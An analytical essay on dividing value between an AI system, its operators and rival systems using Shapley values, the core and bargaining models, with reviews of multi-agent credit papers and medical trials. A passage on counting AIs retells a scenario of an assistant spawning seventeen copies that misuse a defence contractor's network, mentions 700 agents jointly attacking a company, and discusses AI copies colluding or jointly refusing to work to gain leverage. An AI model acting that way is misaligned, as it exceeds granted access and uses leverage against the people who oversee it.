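| Baseline | Operators produce | The AI's difference | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 40 | What having this AI adds to having none |
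| The previous model | 75 | 25 | What the upgrade added |
| A human team | 65, after 30 in extra wages | 35 | What automating the work added |
| The best rival, B | 84 | 16 | What choosing this AI over B added |

These differences assume that each alternative is ready at once and certain to be available. To relax that, let c_j be the extra cost of deploying alternative j instead of the AI, d_j the fraction of the period that passes before it works, and p_j the probability that the operators can get it at all. Suppose that they produce at their unaided rate while they wait, and fall back on 60 if the alternative never comes. Their expected result is

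$$u_j=p_j\bigl[(1-d_j)\,w_j+60\,d_j-c_j\bigr]+60\,(1-p_j)$$

and the AI's difference is 100 − u_j.

If B takes a quarter of the period to install, its result falls from 84 to 78 and the AI's difference rises from 16 to 22. If B also costs 4 more to deploy than the AI, the difference is 26. If there is only an even chance of getting B, it is 33. As that chance goes to zero, the difference approaches 40, the removal counterfactual. (The cost here is that of choosing B at the outset; the cost of leaving an AI after building a business around it belongs to the next section.)

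Doing nothing has no deployment cost or delay and is always available, so the formula gives 60. This figure should be what the operators could produce after reorganising their work. If they carried on as though the AI were still answering their questions, they might produce only 45.

The previous model may still be installed. If so, switching back to it costs almost nothing and takes almost no time, and the main uncertainty is whether its developer has withdrawn it. Comparing the AI with the previous model helps a developer measure progress, but it is a poor measure of how much the operators depend on AI in general, since the older model may already have supplied most of the benefit.

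With a human team, cost and delay can matter more than the quality of the work. The team in the table would produce 95, nearly as much as the AI, but costs too much to compete with B. If recruiting the team also took half the period, the result would be 47.5 and the AI's difference 52.5. That is larger than the removal counterfactual of 40, so the operators would rather have no replacement than hire the team. The 52.5 is a correct comparison with a human team, but it isn't the replacement counterfactual, because nobody would choose that replacement. In the enzyme case too, much of what the AI added may have been speed, and the value of that speed depends on how much would have been lost by having the finding later.

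The difficult term for the best rival is often availability. When operators are choosing a supplier, p_j is the ordinary chance that they can get B. When they are estimating how much they would lose without the AI, it should be the chance of getting B given whatever made the AI unavailable. A dispute with the AI's developer might not affect B. A power failure or a government ban could make both unavailable, and then the loss would be close to 40 even with B on the market.

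The calculation needs some care when there are several possible substitutes and their availability is uncertain. Suppose there is an even chance of getting B at 84, with no delay or extra cost, and the previous model is certain to be available at 75. The operators will use B if they can and the older model if they can't, so they expect 79.5, and the AI's difference is 20.5. Putting each substitute into the formula separately gives 72 for B and 75 for the older model, which would make the difference 25. This is wrong because the figure for B leaves out the older model as a fallback.

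### Replacing an agent's action with a default

Machine-learning researchers arrived at a similar subtraction while studying how to reward many learning programs that act together. In *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, Wolpert and Tumer of NASA's Ames Research Center consider groups whose joint result has a single score, G. Rewarding every agent with G works badly in a large group, because each agent's reward also depends on what all the others did, so the agent can hardly detect the effect of its own action. They compare this to giving employees stock options, which motivate people better in small companies than in large ones.

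Their alternative subtracts the score that the group would have received if the agent had taken some fixed default action while everyone else did exactly the same as before. Wolpert and Lawson (2001), in *Designing Agent Collectives For Systems With Markovian Dynamics*, state it in the same form:

$$D_i=G(a_i,a_{-i})-G(c_i,a_{-i})$$

Here a_i is agent i's action, a_{−i} is the other agents' actions, and c_i is the default action. This quantity is called a difference reward. Wolpert and Tumer named their version the Wonderful Life Utility, after the Frank Capra film. The difference reward is a removal counterfactual if the default is a null action, equivalent to removing the agent from the system, and is closer to a replacement counterfactual otherwise.

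Subtracting the default's outcome doesn't change the agent's incentives, because that outcome doesn't depend on what the agent did. Suppose careful work by the AI leads to 100 and careless work to 70. The rewards are 40 and 10 if the default is worth 60, and 16 and −14 if it is worth 84. Careful work earns 30 more in both cases. An engineer training the AI can therefore choose the default for convenience, but for someone dividing profits, that choice determines whether careful work is credited with 40 or 16.

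The choice of default action makes a large difference to how well agents learn. In *Optimal Reward Functions in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, Wolpert and Tumer had 60 agents decide which nights of the week to attend a bar that is dull when empty and unpleasant when crowded. They tried three defaults: staying home all week, attending every night, and an average action equal to a seventh of a visit each night. The average default did well however many nights the agents had to attend. Attending every night did badly as a default when agents attended only a few nights, but matched the average when they attended six. As the number of nights rose, the stay-at-home default did slightly worse, and rewarding every agent with the group's score did much worse.

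No agent can make a seventh of a visit, and Wolpert and Tumer call that move illegal. This doesn't matter for training, but it would make the figure meaningless as an estimate of what the operators would lose, because such an estimate has to refer to something that could happen. A reward can also train agents well without measuring their contributions accurately. In simulations with 50 agents, Wolpert and Lawson found that some rewards not exactly aligned with the group's score consistently produced better results than exactly aligned rewards, because the less aligned rewards contained less noise.

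Difference rewards also hold everyone else's behaviour fixed. This assumption is reasonable for a single action in a large crowd, but less so for operators who lose their only AI, since they would quickly change how they work.

### Removing one agent from a team of language models

*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies removal to pairs of language models that solve mathematics problems. One model, the Thinker, writes out its reasoning, and the other, the Solver, reads it and gives the final answer. To calculate the Thinker's credit, the method runs the Solver again with only the original problem and subtracts that score from the pair's score. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the Thinker gets 1 when the Solver is right only with the reasoning, 0 when the reasoning doesn't change the score, and −1 when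 the Solver is right only without it.

Li and colleagues don't do the same for the Solver, because removing it would leave no answer to score. Instead, they give it a signal that combines the pair's result with the result the Solver gets alone. The operators in the running example are like the Solver in that removing them leaves nothing, so a strict removal rule would credit them with all 100.

Training with this credit gave modest and uneven gains. In the main comparison, with four base models, accuracy on the test set MATH500 was 1 to 2.2 percentage points higher than when both agents received the same reward. On AMC23, a much smaller test, one model's accuracy rose from 25% to 35% and another's fell from 57.5% to 45%. The method also used extra computation to check the additional answers, and the comparison did not correct for that. The credit compares the Thinker with no Thinker at all,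 so a designer can't use it to judge whether some other model would do the job better.

Such calculations can also include deployment costs. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes a procedure that replays a team's behaviour with and without a request for information, then adjusts the resulting credit for the opportunity cost.

Researchers sometimes use the name "Shapley" for methods that actually measure the effect of removing one member. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) presents a Shapley-based method for teams in which a planner assigns subtasks to workers. The paper gives the full Shapley formula but describes the exact calculation as intractable, so the method instead masks one worker at a time and records the change in the final score. The planner's credit is a scaled average of its workers' positive credits. After training, 12.96% of the workers had positive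 credit, 4.40% had negative credit, and nearly 83% had none.

The paper takes this as a sign that much of the work in such teams may be redundant or neutral, but removing one worker at a time can't distinguish the two. If two workers find the same essential fact, masking either one alone changes nothing, so both get zero, as Newton and Leibniz did. A designer who dismissed both on that evidence would lose the fact. An actual Shapley calculation would give each worker a positive share.

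Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, use substitution instead. They return a team of language models to the moment before one agent wrote a message, replace that message with another from the same model, and let the rest of the team continue to the end. A message's credit is its average result minus the average for the alternatives. Chen and colleagues argue that deleting an agent measures the value of its presence, while substitution measures the value of the particular message. Deletion also gives the later agents an input unlike any they would normally read. That unusual input shifts the credit of every alternative message at that point by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which message ranks best, but it can distort comparisons between agents.

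On a two-agent team, using four continuations per message ranked the alternatives with a correlation of 0.69 against a more thorough reference, while a separate model trained to predict the results reached 0.29. However, comparing an AI's messages with alternatives from the same model doesn't measure what its operators would lose by replacing it. An AI that always produced 100 for its operators would get zero credit on average, because each message is no better than the others it might have written, but the operators would still lose 16 by switching to B.

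The method requires a record of everything that affects the outcome, so that the team can start again from the same point. This is feasible for programs that communicate only through text, but not for a firm whose employees remember last year. Sempere similarly notes that making forecasters forget what they had read would reveal more about what each prediction contributed, but that this is possible only with bots. So operators can't observe the 84 for B the way Chen and colleagues observe an alternative message. They can instead give B a sample of the same tasks, which should work reasonably well for short, separate jobs but much less well for a project in which every later decision depended on what the AI did first.

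## How the pool of replacements changes the AI's share

Without the AI, the operators can produce 84 only if they can get B. B's owner could refuse to supply it, just as the AI's developer could refuse to supply the AI, so B is also a player. Suppose that neither system produces anything without the operators, and that operators with both systems would use the AI and leave B idle, so all three players together produce 100. The three players can arrive in six orders.

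| Order of arrival | The AI adds | B adds | The operators add |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, B, operators | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| B, AI, operators | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| AI, operators, B | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| B, operators, AI | 16 | 0 | 84 |
| Operators, AI, B | 40 | 0 | 60 |
| Operators, B, AI | 16 | 24 | 60 |
| Average | 12 | 4 | 84 |

Adding B to the game lowers the AI's credit from 20 to 12, although the AI does the same work. Half of the lost 8 goes to the operators and half to B, which does no work.

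The size of the drop depends on how good B is. Let b be what the operators would produce with B, anywhere from 60 to 100, after the costs of deploying it. The AI adds nothing in the three orders in which it arrives before the operators. It adds 40 if it arrives after the operators but before B, which happens in one order, and 100 − b in the two orders in which it arrives last. Its credit is therefore

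$$\phi_{\text{AI}}=\frac{40+2(100-b)}{6}$$

If B is useless, b is 60 and the AI's share stays at 20. If B is as good as the AI, the AI and B get 6.7 each. In between, each one-point increase in b lowers the AI's share by a third of a point.

An analyst could instead treat B as something the operators already have, and raise their standalone worth from 60 to 84. The AI's credit would then be half of 16, or 8. This is better if nobody can withhold B, for example because it is a free model that the operators have downloaded to their own machines. The AI gets 12 rather than 8 when B has an owner who wants to be paid, because B is then less useful to the operators than a free model would be.

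### Perfect substitutes

The replacement pool is the set of other systems or people that the operators could use instead of the AI. Suppose that there are m equally good systems, counting the AI, and that the operators produce 100 with any one of them and no more with several. A given system adds 40 only if the operators arrive first and it arrives second. The operators are first in one of every m + 1 orders, and the given system comes next in one of every m of those. So the credit of each system, and of all of them together, is

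$$\phi_{\text{each}}=\frac{40}{m(m+1)},\qquad \phi_{\text{all}}=\frac{40}{m+1}$$

| Number of systems | Credit of each | Credit of all together | Loss if one disappears | Loss if all disappear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 6.7 | 13.3 | 0 | 40 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 10 | 0 | 40 |
| 9 | 0.44 | 4 | 0 | 40 |
| 99 | 0.004 | 0.4 | 0 | 40 |

Each system's removal counterfactual drops to zero once there are two systems. Its Shapley value falls more gradually, but it is also close to zero when the pool is large. The operators would still lose 40 if every system disappeared at once.

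This kind of game comes from economics. *Ownership and the Production Function* (Shapley and Shubik, 1967) studies a capitalist who owns land and peasants who own none. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) restates the model with a landlord who owns a cornfield but does not work in it. If the landlord arrives in position k, he adds the whole crop that the k − 1 labourers before him can grow, so his credit is the average of those crops over all positions. If the operators take the landlord's place and the AI systems take the labourers', and the crop is 60 with no system and 100 with one or more, the operators get (60 + 100m)/(m + 1), which is 100 − 40/(m + 1), as above.

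Shapley compares this division with a competitive market, in which each labourer earns what the last one adds when everyone is working. That wage is the labourer's removal counterfactual. It can be higher or lower than the Shapley value, depending on how the crop grows with the number of labourers. The removal counterfactual is lower than the Shapley value for perfect substitutes and higher for two AI systems that are useful only together. Each of those two systems adds 40 when it arrives last, but its Shapley value is 13.3.

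Having many AIs does not by itself reduce their joint share. Suppose that each of m systems did a separate part of the work and added 40/m whatever the other systems did. Each would arrive after the operators half the time, so together they would get 20, whatever the number of systems. Their joint share falls only when they can do each other's work. Stancsics (2024), in *The value of being indispensable*, applies the same kind of averaging to bargaining between a few central players and a continuum of very small ones, a model that would suit operators who run many minor agents.

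Real pools contain systems of different quality. Because the Shapley value is additive, we can divide the AI's 40 into layers according to how many systems could supply each layer. Suppose a third system, C, would let the operators produce 75. All three systems can supply the first 15 above 60, the AI and B can supply the next 9, and only the AI can supply the last 16. Applying the formula for m substitutes to each layer gives

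$$\phi_{\text{AI}}=\frac{15}{3\cdot4}+\frac{9}{2\cdot3}+\frac{16}{1\cdot2}=10.75$$

So C lowers the AI's credit from 12 to 10.75, even though the operators would never choose C while B was available. More systems of B's quality or worse would lower it further, but never below 8, because the AI always splits the last 16 equally with the operators. In a crowded market, the AI's credit approaches half of its replacement counterfactual.

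### The core

Another way to account for replacements is to ask which divisions would survive if the parties could leave. The core is the set of divisions that no coalition can improve on by producing on its own. *Cooperative Games* (Serrano, 2007) presents the core as a prediction of what players will agree to when any group can break away, and the Shapley value as an answer to the question of what they ought to get.

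With only the AI and the operators in the game, the core contains every division that gives the operators at least 60 and the AI at least 0, so the AI can get anything from 0 to 40. Adding B narrows that range to 0 to 16. The AI and the operators can produce 100 without B, so B gets nothing. The AI can get at most 16 because the operators and B can produce 84 without it. This upper limit equals the replacement counterfactual for any b from 60 to 100.

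If B is a perfect substitute, the limit is zero, so in the core both systems get nothing and the operators keep all 100. Adding more identical systems does not change this division.

The core can therefore change abruptly when one more system appears. Shapley illustrates the contrast with a market for gloves, where a left and a right glove are worth $1 as a pair and nothing separately. Suppose there are four operators and four identical AIs, each AI can serve only one operator, and each pairing gains 40. By symmetry, each AI's Shapley value is 20. Adding a fifth AI lowers it to about 11.9, according to Shapley's figures for gloves, while the core then gives the AIs nothing. In large markets with a fixed ratio of buyers to sellers, the Shapley value also approaches the competitive result.

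Shapley notes that owners on the crowded side could collude. If there is one right glove too many, two owners of right gloves could withdraw, with or without compensation, and make right gloves the scarce ones. This would waste a pair, but he thinks the threat is credible enough that it might well raise the price. Such threats don't affect the core because the colluding owners can't produce anything by themselves. Likewise, AIs with a standalone worth of zero would get nothing in the core, even if they could make the operators lose 40 by refusing together.

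### Credit for a system that nobody runs

It seems odd that B gets 4 for sitting idle. The forum post *worked examples of shapley values* describes a similar case, a factory with ten assembly stations where each worker at a station produces $500 of profit a day. With ten workers, the Shapley value is $2,500 for the owner and $250 for each worker. An eleventh worker has no station and produces nothing, but the owner's value rises to $2,708.33 and every worker, including the eleventh, gets $208.33. The post calls this strange and suggests that the Shapley value may not be a good way to divide money in a company.

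One commenter attributed the payment to the threat of undercutting. The unemployed worker can offer to do somebody's job for slightly less, so those who have jobs each pay him a little not to. Another replied that many payments would fit this story, and that the owner should be able to push wages down almost to nothing, as the core predicts. The solar-cell example disproves a third commenter's claim that in any superadditive game no group can gain by abandoning the Shapley division. The game with B is superadditive, but the Shapley value gives the AI and the operators a total of 96, when they could produce 100 without B.

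A bargaining procedure that Serrano describes, due to the economists Hart and Mas-Colell, makes it clearer where B's 4 comes from. A random draw selects one party to propose a division, and all the others have to accept it. If anyone refuses, the proposer may have to leave for good. In the simplest version a proposer always leaves after a refusal:

- If the AI's developer proposes and fails, the operators and B will have 84 to divide, which gives the operators 72 and B 12. The developer has to offer them that much and keeps 16.
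- If B's owner proposes and fails, the AI and the operators can still produce 100 and will take 20 and 80. B's owner keeps nothing.
- If the operators propose, they keep all 100, because the two systems are worth nothing without them.

The averages are 12 for the AI, 4 for B and 84 for the operators, which equal the Shapley values. B gets something only when the AI's developer makes the offer, and only because the rules require B's consent.

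Operators who have chosen the AI don't usually need B's consent. They can use B's price list in their negotiations and then have no further contact with B's owner. This is a good reason not to pay B, and an even better reason not to list B as a producer of the solar cell. But if we leave B out of the game altogether, the AI's credit returns to 20 and no longer reflects how replaceable it is. A compromise is to include B when estimating what the AI's position is worth and leave it out when recording who did the work.

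People are more willing to pay a redundant party than one might expect. In experiments reported in *Fairness through the Lens of Cooperative Game Theory* (de Clippel and Rozen, 2020), people with no stake in the result divided money among three recipients after seeing what each coalition was worth. When the worths came from the recipients' performance on a quiz, the average choice put about 37% of the weight on the Shapley value and the rest on an equal split. The subjects also gave money to recipients who added nothing to any coalition. In another version, they divided $900 among three imaginary musicians who could have played as duos for $800, $600 or $400, and the weight on the Shapley value was about one and a half times as large. The recipients in all these experiments were real or imaginary people, so the appeal of an equal split may not extend to idle software.

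Economists who model bargaining as a series of alternating offers often reach yet another answer. In many such models, an alternative changes the usual division only if it would give a party more than its usual share. The operators would get 80 by splitting the gain equally with the AI, so a free B with which they could produce only 75 would not change the division. If they could produce 84 with a free B, they would insist on 84 and the AI would get 16.

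| Method | The AI's share if b = 75 | If b = 84 | If b = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value without B | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Shapley value with B as a player | 15 | 12 | 6.7 |
| Shapley value with B free to the operators | 12.5 | 8 | 0 |
| Alternating offers, with B free to the operators | 20 | 16 | 0 |
| Core | 0 to 25 | 0 to 16 | 0 |

Only the first method ignores b. The others reduce the AI's share when the replacement is good enough, but they differ in when the reduction starts and how large it is. An estimate of what the AI's developer can charge should probably rely more on the last two rows, because the operators rarely need the suppliers they rejected to agree to anything.

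### Who belongs in the pool

The number of systems in the pool affects the AI's share so much that we need a rule for counting them. The test we used for operators also works here, so replacements count separately if each could refuse when the others agreed. Product names are a poor guide. If five companies sell assistants that run on one developer's model, and the developer can withdraw it from all five, the operators have only one supplier.

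The test matters most for copies of the AI. A thousand copies, treated as separate players, would together get 40/1001, or about 0.04. But if one developer decides whether they all work, they count as one player and get 20.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, discuss a similar problem in law. In their opening story, an assistant starts seventeen copies of itself to improve a home's internet connection, and the copies consult models from other companies. Months later the FBI arrives because one of the AIs had used a defence contractor's network. Arbel and colleagues ask whether the original and its copies are one agent or eighteen. They distinguish "thin" identification, which connects an AI's actions to a responsible human, from "thick" identification, which separates the AIs themselves into lasting units with coherent goals.

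The thin kind is enough to count players if humans control the supply, because the player is then whoever can withhold the system. If AIs could decide for themselves whether to work, we would need the thick kind. Arbel and colleagues propose companies that humans own and AIs run. They expect the AIs running such a company to share control only with AIs that have the same goals, because otherwise they would risk losing the company's money and computing hardware. If they are right, each company would be a natural player, but their prediction so far rests on an argument about incentives and selection, not on observation.

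Shared goals make a joint refusal more likely but don't guarantee it. The copies must also be able to coordinate, or at least predict each other. In July 2026 about 700 AI agents jointly attacked another company's systems, so coordination on that scale is possible.

The Owen value, used earlier to group operators, can also group copies. *Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value* (2025) defines a first stage in which a set of blocs is worth what all their members can produce together. *Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes* (2025) describes the second stage as negotiation inside each bloc. This stage depends on what some members could achieve with the other blocs if their own partners stayed out. According to *Fast Algorithms for Game-Theoretic Centrality Measures* (2015), the Owen value is the only rule that satisfies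 efficiency, the null-player condition, additivity, symmetry for players and symmetry for blocs.

Ten copies negotiating as one bloc face the operators as a single party, so they get 20 together, or 2 each. As ten separate players they would get 3.6 together, or 0.36 each. A bloc can also contain unequal systems. If the AI and the original B, with which the operators produce 84, negotiate together, they get 20 instead of 16. If each had negotiated without its partner, the AI would have got 20 from the operators and B would have got 12. The Shapley value of this internal game gives the AI 14 and B 6, so each gains 2 from the alliance and the operators lose 4.

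These figures assume that no copy leaves the bloc. Operators facing ten copies could offer one of them 5 to leave, which is more than the 2 it gets in the bloc. A developer with a contract covering all ten can prevent this. Copies that decide for themselves might not be able to prevent it, even if they are identical, because the operators can make the offer to only one.

### When making copies pays

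A published theorem seems to contradict the result that copies get less than a single AI. In *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020) study players who copy what they own and take part under several names. For example, a data seller might register the same file twice. The second copy adds nothing to any coalition that already has the first. In a submodular game, a player never adds more to a larger coalition than to a smaller one contained in it. Han and colleagues prove that in such games, splitting into two identities this way never lowers a player's total Shapley value and can raise it.

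In one of their examples, a player in a three-player game adds 3 when it arrives first, 2 on average when it arrives second and 1 when it arrives last, so its Shapley value is 2. If it registers twice, the two identities together get 7/3. Their total is higher because only the first copy to arrive adds anything, and that copy tends to arrive earlier than a single player would, which is an advantage when contributions shrink as the coalition grows.

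The AI's contributions do the opposite. It adds nothing when it arrives first and 40 when it arrives after the operators, so arriving early is a disadvantage. With m copies, the chance that at least one arrives before the operators is m/(m + 1), and in that case all the copies get nothing. Han and colleagues' formula for the total after copying gives the same 40/(m + 1). Their proof that copying pays doesn't apply, because this game isn't submodular. (Copying would pay for an AI that could produce more alone than it adds to the operators.)

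Segal (2003), in *Collusion, Exclusion, and Inclusion in Random-Order Bargaining*, gives a condition that covers both cases. Two players gain joint credit by merging if the other players reduce their complementarity, meaning how much more the two add together than the sum of what each adds alone. They lose credit if the other players increase it. Without the operators, two copies of the AI are worth 0 together or apart, so their complementarity is 0. With the operators present, each copy would add 40 alone, but both together also add only 40, so their complementarity falls to −40. Merging therefore raises the copies' joint credit, from 13.3 to 20.

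Segal also separates a merger into two rights: the right to exclude the other party's resource and the right to use it. Here the right to use a second, identical copy adds nothing, so the whole gain of 6.7 comes from the right to keep that copy away from the operators. A developer could therefore get the full benefit of buying a rival system without running it.

The Banzhaf value, which is the plain average over coalitions, keeps the AIs' total the same when one AI is split into two copies. One AI gets 20, and two copies get 10 each. But with two copies the operators' Banzhaf value is 90, so the shares add up to 110, and with three copies the AIs' total falls to 15. Deciding who can really refuse separately is better than changing the formula.

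### Two operators and one AI

Operators can also compete for the AI. Suppose two firms each produce 60 alone and 100 with the AI, but the AI can work for only one of them. Together the firms produce 120 without the AI and 160 with it. The AI's credit is 26.7, the same as when either of two operators was enough, and each firm's is 66.7. In the core, the AI gets the whole gain of 40, because if one firm tried to keep part of it, the other could offer the AI more.

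The second firm can improve the AI's position even if it has less use for the AI and the AI never works there. If the AI would add only 25 at the second firm, its credit is 24.2, compared with 20 without that firm. In the core, the AI gets at least 25, the most the second firm could offer.

Serrano describes a parliament of 100 seats in which the same thing happens. When one party has 90 seats and five others have two each, the large party's Shapley value is 1 and the small parties get nothing. When two parties have 48 seats each and four have one seat each, each large party gets 0.3 and each small party gets 0.1, ten times its share of the seats, because each large party needs small parties' votes to win without the other.

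Firms often don't have to compete for software in this way, since a model can usually serve two firms at once. If the AI adds 40 to each firm regardless of the other, all three parties together produce 200 and the AI's credit is 40, with 20 from each firm. The core then allows it anything from 0 to 80. Selling to both firms makes more money available, but the developer can no longer threaten to go to the other firm instead. A developer who expects to do badly in negotiations might prefer to sell exclusive rights, because the core would then give the AI the full 40.

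### Switching costs

B may start as a good replacement but become a poor one once the operators have adopted the AI. They may have retrained their staff and connected the AI to all their records, and they would have to repeat much of that work for B. If switching reduces the value they get from B by s, they can fall back on only 84 − s.

| Cost of leaving the AI | The operators' result with B | Replacement counterfactual | The AI's credit | B's credit |
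|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84 | 16 | 12 | 4 |
| 10 | 74 | 26 | 15.3 | 2.3 |
| 24 or more | 60 | 40 | 20 | 0 |

At a cost of 24 or more, B's availability makes no difference, because the operators would do at least as well with no AI. The AI has not improved, and B's advertised price may be the same as before.

The effect depends on which system came first. If the operators had started with B and leaving it reduced output by 20, they would produce 80 after switching to the AI and 84 by staying with B, so they would stay. The AI's credit would then be 3.3 and B's 5.3, although the AI would have been the better choice at the start.

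The operators can also become less able to work without any AI. Suppose that, like the firm that let its engineers go, they could produce only 30 unaided, but still 74 with B. The AI's credit rises to 20.3 and B's to 7.3, because the operators now need one system or the other more than they did. The AI's replacement counterfactual stays at 26.

Operators might therefore pay to keep B usable, perhaps by giving it a small part of the work all the time. If high switching costs remove B from the pool, the operators' Shapley value falls from 84 to 80, so operators who expect to receive their Shapley value might spend up to 4 to prevent this. But the least that the core guarantees them falls from 84 to 60, so operators who fear getting only that minimum might spend up to 24. They could also agree on a long-term price before they adopt the AI, while B is still an alternative. This protects them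 only if the AI's developer can't reopen the agreement once they depend on the AI.

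## What happens when shares between people and AI systems are computed

The solar-cell figures are invented. To divide a real outcome between an AI and the people who use it, someone has to measure what the people achieve alone, what the AI achieves alone and what they achieve together. Some medical trials have measured all three.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 UK adults to read medical scenarios, list the conditions that might be responsible and choose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Each participant was randomly assigned to use either one of three older language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

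The models alone identified at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. People without a model had 1.76 times the odds of success, which means they succeeded in at most about 48% of cases. The models alone identified the right course of action in 56.3% of cases. People did so in about 43%, with no significant difference between those with and without a model.

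An older trial, from 2024, has exact figures for all three results that the two-party formula turns into shares. Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians complex diagnostic cases. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, reports median scores of 74% for physicians with conventional resources, 76% for physicians who also had GPT-4, and 92% for GPT-4 alone.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together | AI's credit | People's credit |
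|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conditions (Bean and colleagues) | 48 | 95 | 34.5 | 41 | −6 |
| Course of action (Bean and colleagues) | 43 | 56 | 43 | 28 | 15 |
| Diagnosis (Goh and colleagues) | 74 | 92 | 76 | 47 | 29 |

The first row uses the upper limits of 48 and 34.5, and lower figures would make the people's credit more negative.

GPT-4 gets 47 of the 76 points in diagnosis, although giving it to physicians raised their score by only 2. The first row is stranger. The AI's credit is larger than the whole joint result, yet people would have done about 14 points better without it. This happens because, with two parties, the difference between their credits always equals the difference between their standalone worths:

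$$\phi_{\text{AI}}-\phi_{\text{people}}=v(\text{AI})-v(\text{people})$$

How well a person and an AI work together changes both credits by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the gap between them. An AI that performs very well alone but doesn't help its users will therefore get more credit than they do. If these shares determined payment, the people in the first row would owe the AI's developer money even though the AI made their answers worse.

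We can use the same formula to draw a conclusion about newer models from rankings alone. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested 101 American generalist physicians on cases of the kind they would refer to specialists. Physicians with access to GPT-5.4 wrote better treatment plans than physicians without AI, but scored below the leading models working alone. Under the formula, a model that outscores physicians working without AI gets more than half of any joint score.

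However, "together" in this trial could mean that physicians had access to GPT-5.4 or that they used it. Some physicians with access never used it, and the average conversation had only 1.8 exchanges. The improvement was larger among physicians who used AI, but they chose to use it and may have differed from the others in other ways. An analyst estimating the worth of access should include everyone who had the model, while estimating the worth of use requires correcting for that choice.

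People and AI systems working together often produce less than the better of the two would alone. *Confirmation bias* (2025) summarises a review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, who found this pattern on average, though not in the studies from 2022 and 2023 taken separately. When the AI was better than the people, the combination usually did worse than the AI alone, but when the people were better, it beat both. In the first case, people's marginal contribution to the AI is negative, so their credit is less than half of what they could achieve alone.

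### What the parties could have achieved together

A coalition's worth is what its members can produce together, which may be more than they produced in a trial. In Goh and colleagues' trial, physicians who copied out GPT-4's answers would have scored about 92. With 92 as the joint worth, the AI's credit is 55 and the physicians' is 37, each 8 points higher than when the joint worth is the score measured in the trial.

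Wu and colleagues found that if physicians had added every recommendation from GPT-5.4 to their own plans, the combined plans would have outscored both the physicians' own plans and GPT-5.4 as they had used it. So the physicians knew useful things that the model had left out. The actual joint score is the right one for dividing credit for what happened, but the hypothetical score is more useful to a hospital deciding whether to train its staff to use the model.

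Taking all of a model's advice isn't always a good plan, since only 34% of the conditions that models suggested in Bean and colleagues' trial were correct. The models' advantage disappeared during the conversations. They mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, compared with 91% to 99% when the researchers supplied the full scenario. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, users left necessary information out of their first message. Even when a model mentioned a relevant condition, users often omitted it from their final answer.

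The Shapley value assigns half of this loss to each side, no matter which side caused it. That may be reasonable if neither side could have prevented the loss alone. But if users ignored a correct answer on the screen, it seems wrong to lower the AI's credit as much as theirs.

Bean and colleagues found no good way to estimate the joint result without the cost of recruiting people. When they replaced the participants with language models playing patients, the simulated pairs did better than the real ones, and the two sets of results were only weakly correlated. Scores on medical exam questions were also largely uncorrelated with how people did.

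### How precise are the shares?

The 95% confidence interval was −4 to 8 points for the benefit of giving physicians GPT-4, and 2 to 30 points for the model's advantage over physicians working alone. If we keep the joint score at 76 and vary only the model's advantage, the credit ranges from a nearly equal split of 39 for the AI and 37 for the physicians to 53 for the AI and 23 for the physicians. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a review of similar trials, describes the comparison with the model alone as exploratory.

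The result also depends on the task. The same review reports a trial with 92 physicians in which GPT-4 raised scores for managing patients' care by 6.5 points but added about two minutes per case. If the physicians' time is valuable, the value of those extra minutes must be subtracted from the value of the higher scores before anything is divided.

Another problem is that the outcome without either the people or the AI isn't always worth 0. Someone choosing at random among the five courses of action in Bean and colleagues' trial would be right 20% of the time. If we treat those 20 points as luck, 23 of the 43 points remain to divide, and the AI gets 18 and the people 5. Wu and colleagues included a similar baseline, in which the physician does nothing. Doing nothing carried a potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, compared with 2.9% to 24.6% for the AI systems. A system that avoids severe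 harm in 97% of cases can be credited with at most 34 of those 97 points, because doing nothing would have achieved the other 63.

### What "AI alone" leaves out

The figures for the AI alone assume a lot of human help. Researchers chose the cases, typed them in, arranged access to the model and scored its answers. *A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots* points out that the chatbot working alone received the entire clinical case. (That does not fully explain its advantage. Some physicians also pasted in the whole case, and they scored no higher than those who typed short questions.)

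GPT-4 scored 92 with a different set of operators, who gave it everything it needed and then didn't intervene. That score doesn't show what GPT-4 could do if its operators refused to run it. Under the solar-cell definition of standalone worth, its standalone score would be 0, because nobody would have given it a case or any computing power. The AI's credit would then be 1, half of the 2 points it added, and the physicians' would be 75.

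We can also count whoever supplies the case and the computing as a third player, the host. Suppose the AI and the host score 92 together, the physicians score 74 alone or with just one of the other two, and all three score 76. Every other coalition scores 0.

| How the AI's worth enters | AI | Physicians | Host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' help counted as part of the AI | 47 | 29 | not listed |
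| AI worth nothing without its operators | 1 | 75 | not listed |
| Host listed as a separate player | 16 | 44 | 16 |

The same trial gives the AI 1, 16 or 47, depending on who counts as helping it. The figure of 47 would be a poor guide to the AI's power, because most of it depends on researchers who could have stopped at any time.

### An operator who adds no information

The ResQu (responsibility quantification) model measures an operator's share without running anyone alone. It asks how much of the operator's behaviour we could predict from the machine's output. Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, define the operator's causal responsibility as

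$$\text{Resp}=\frac{H(X\mid Y)}{H(X)}$$

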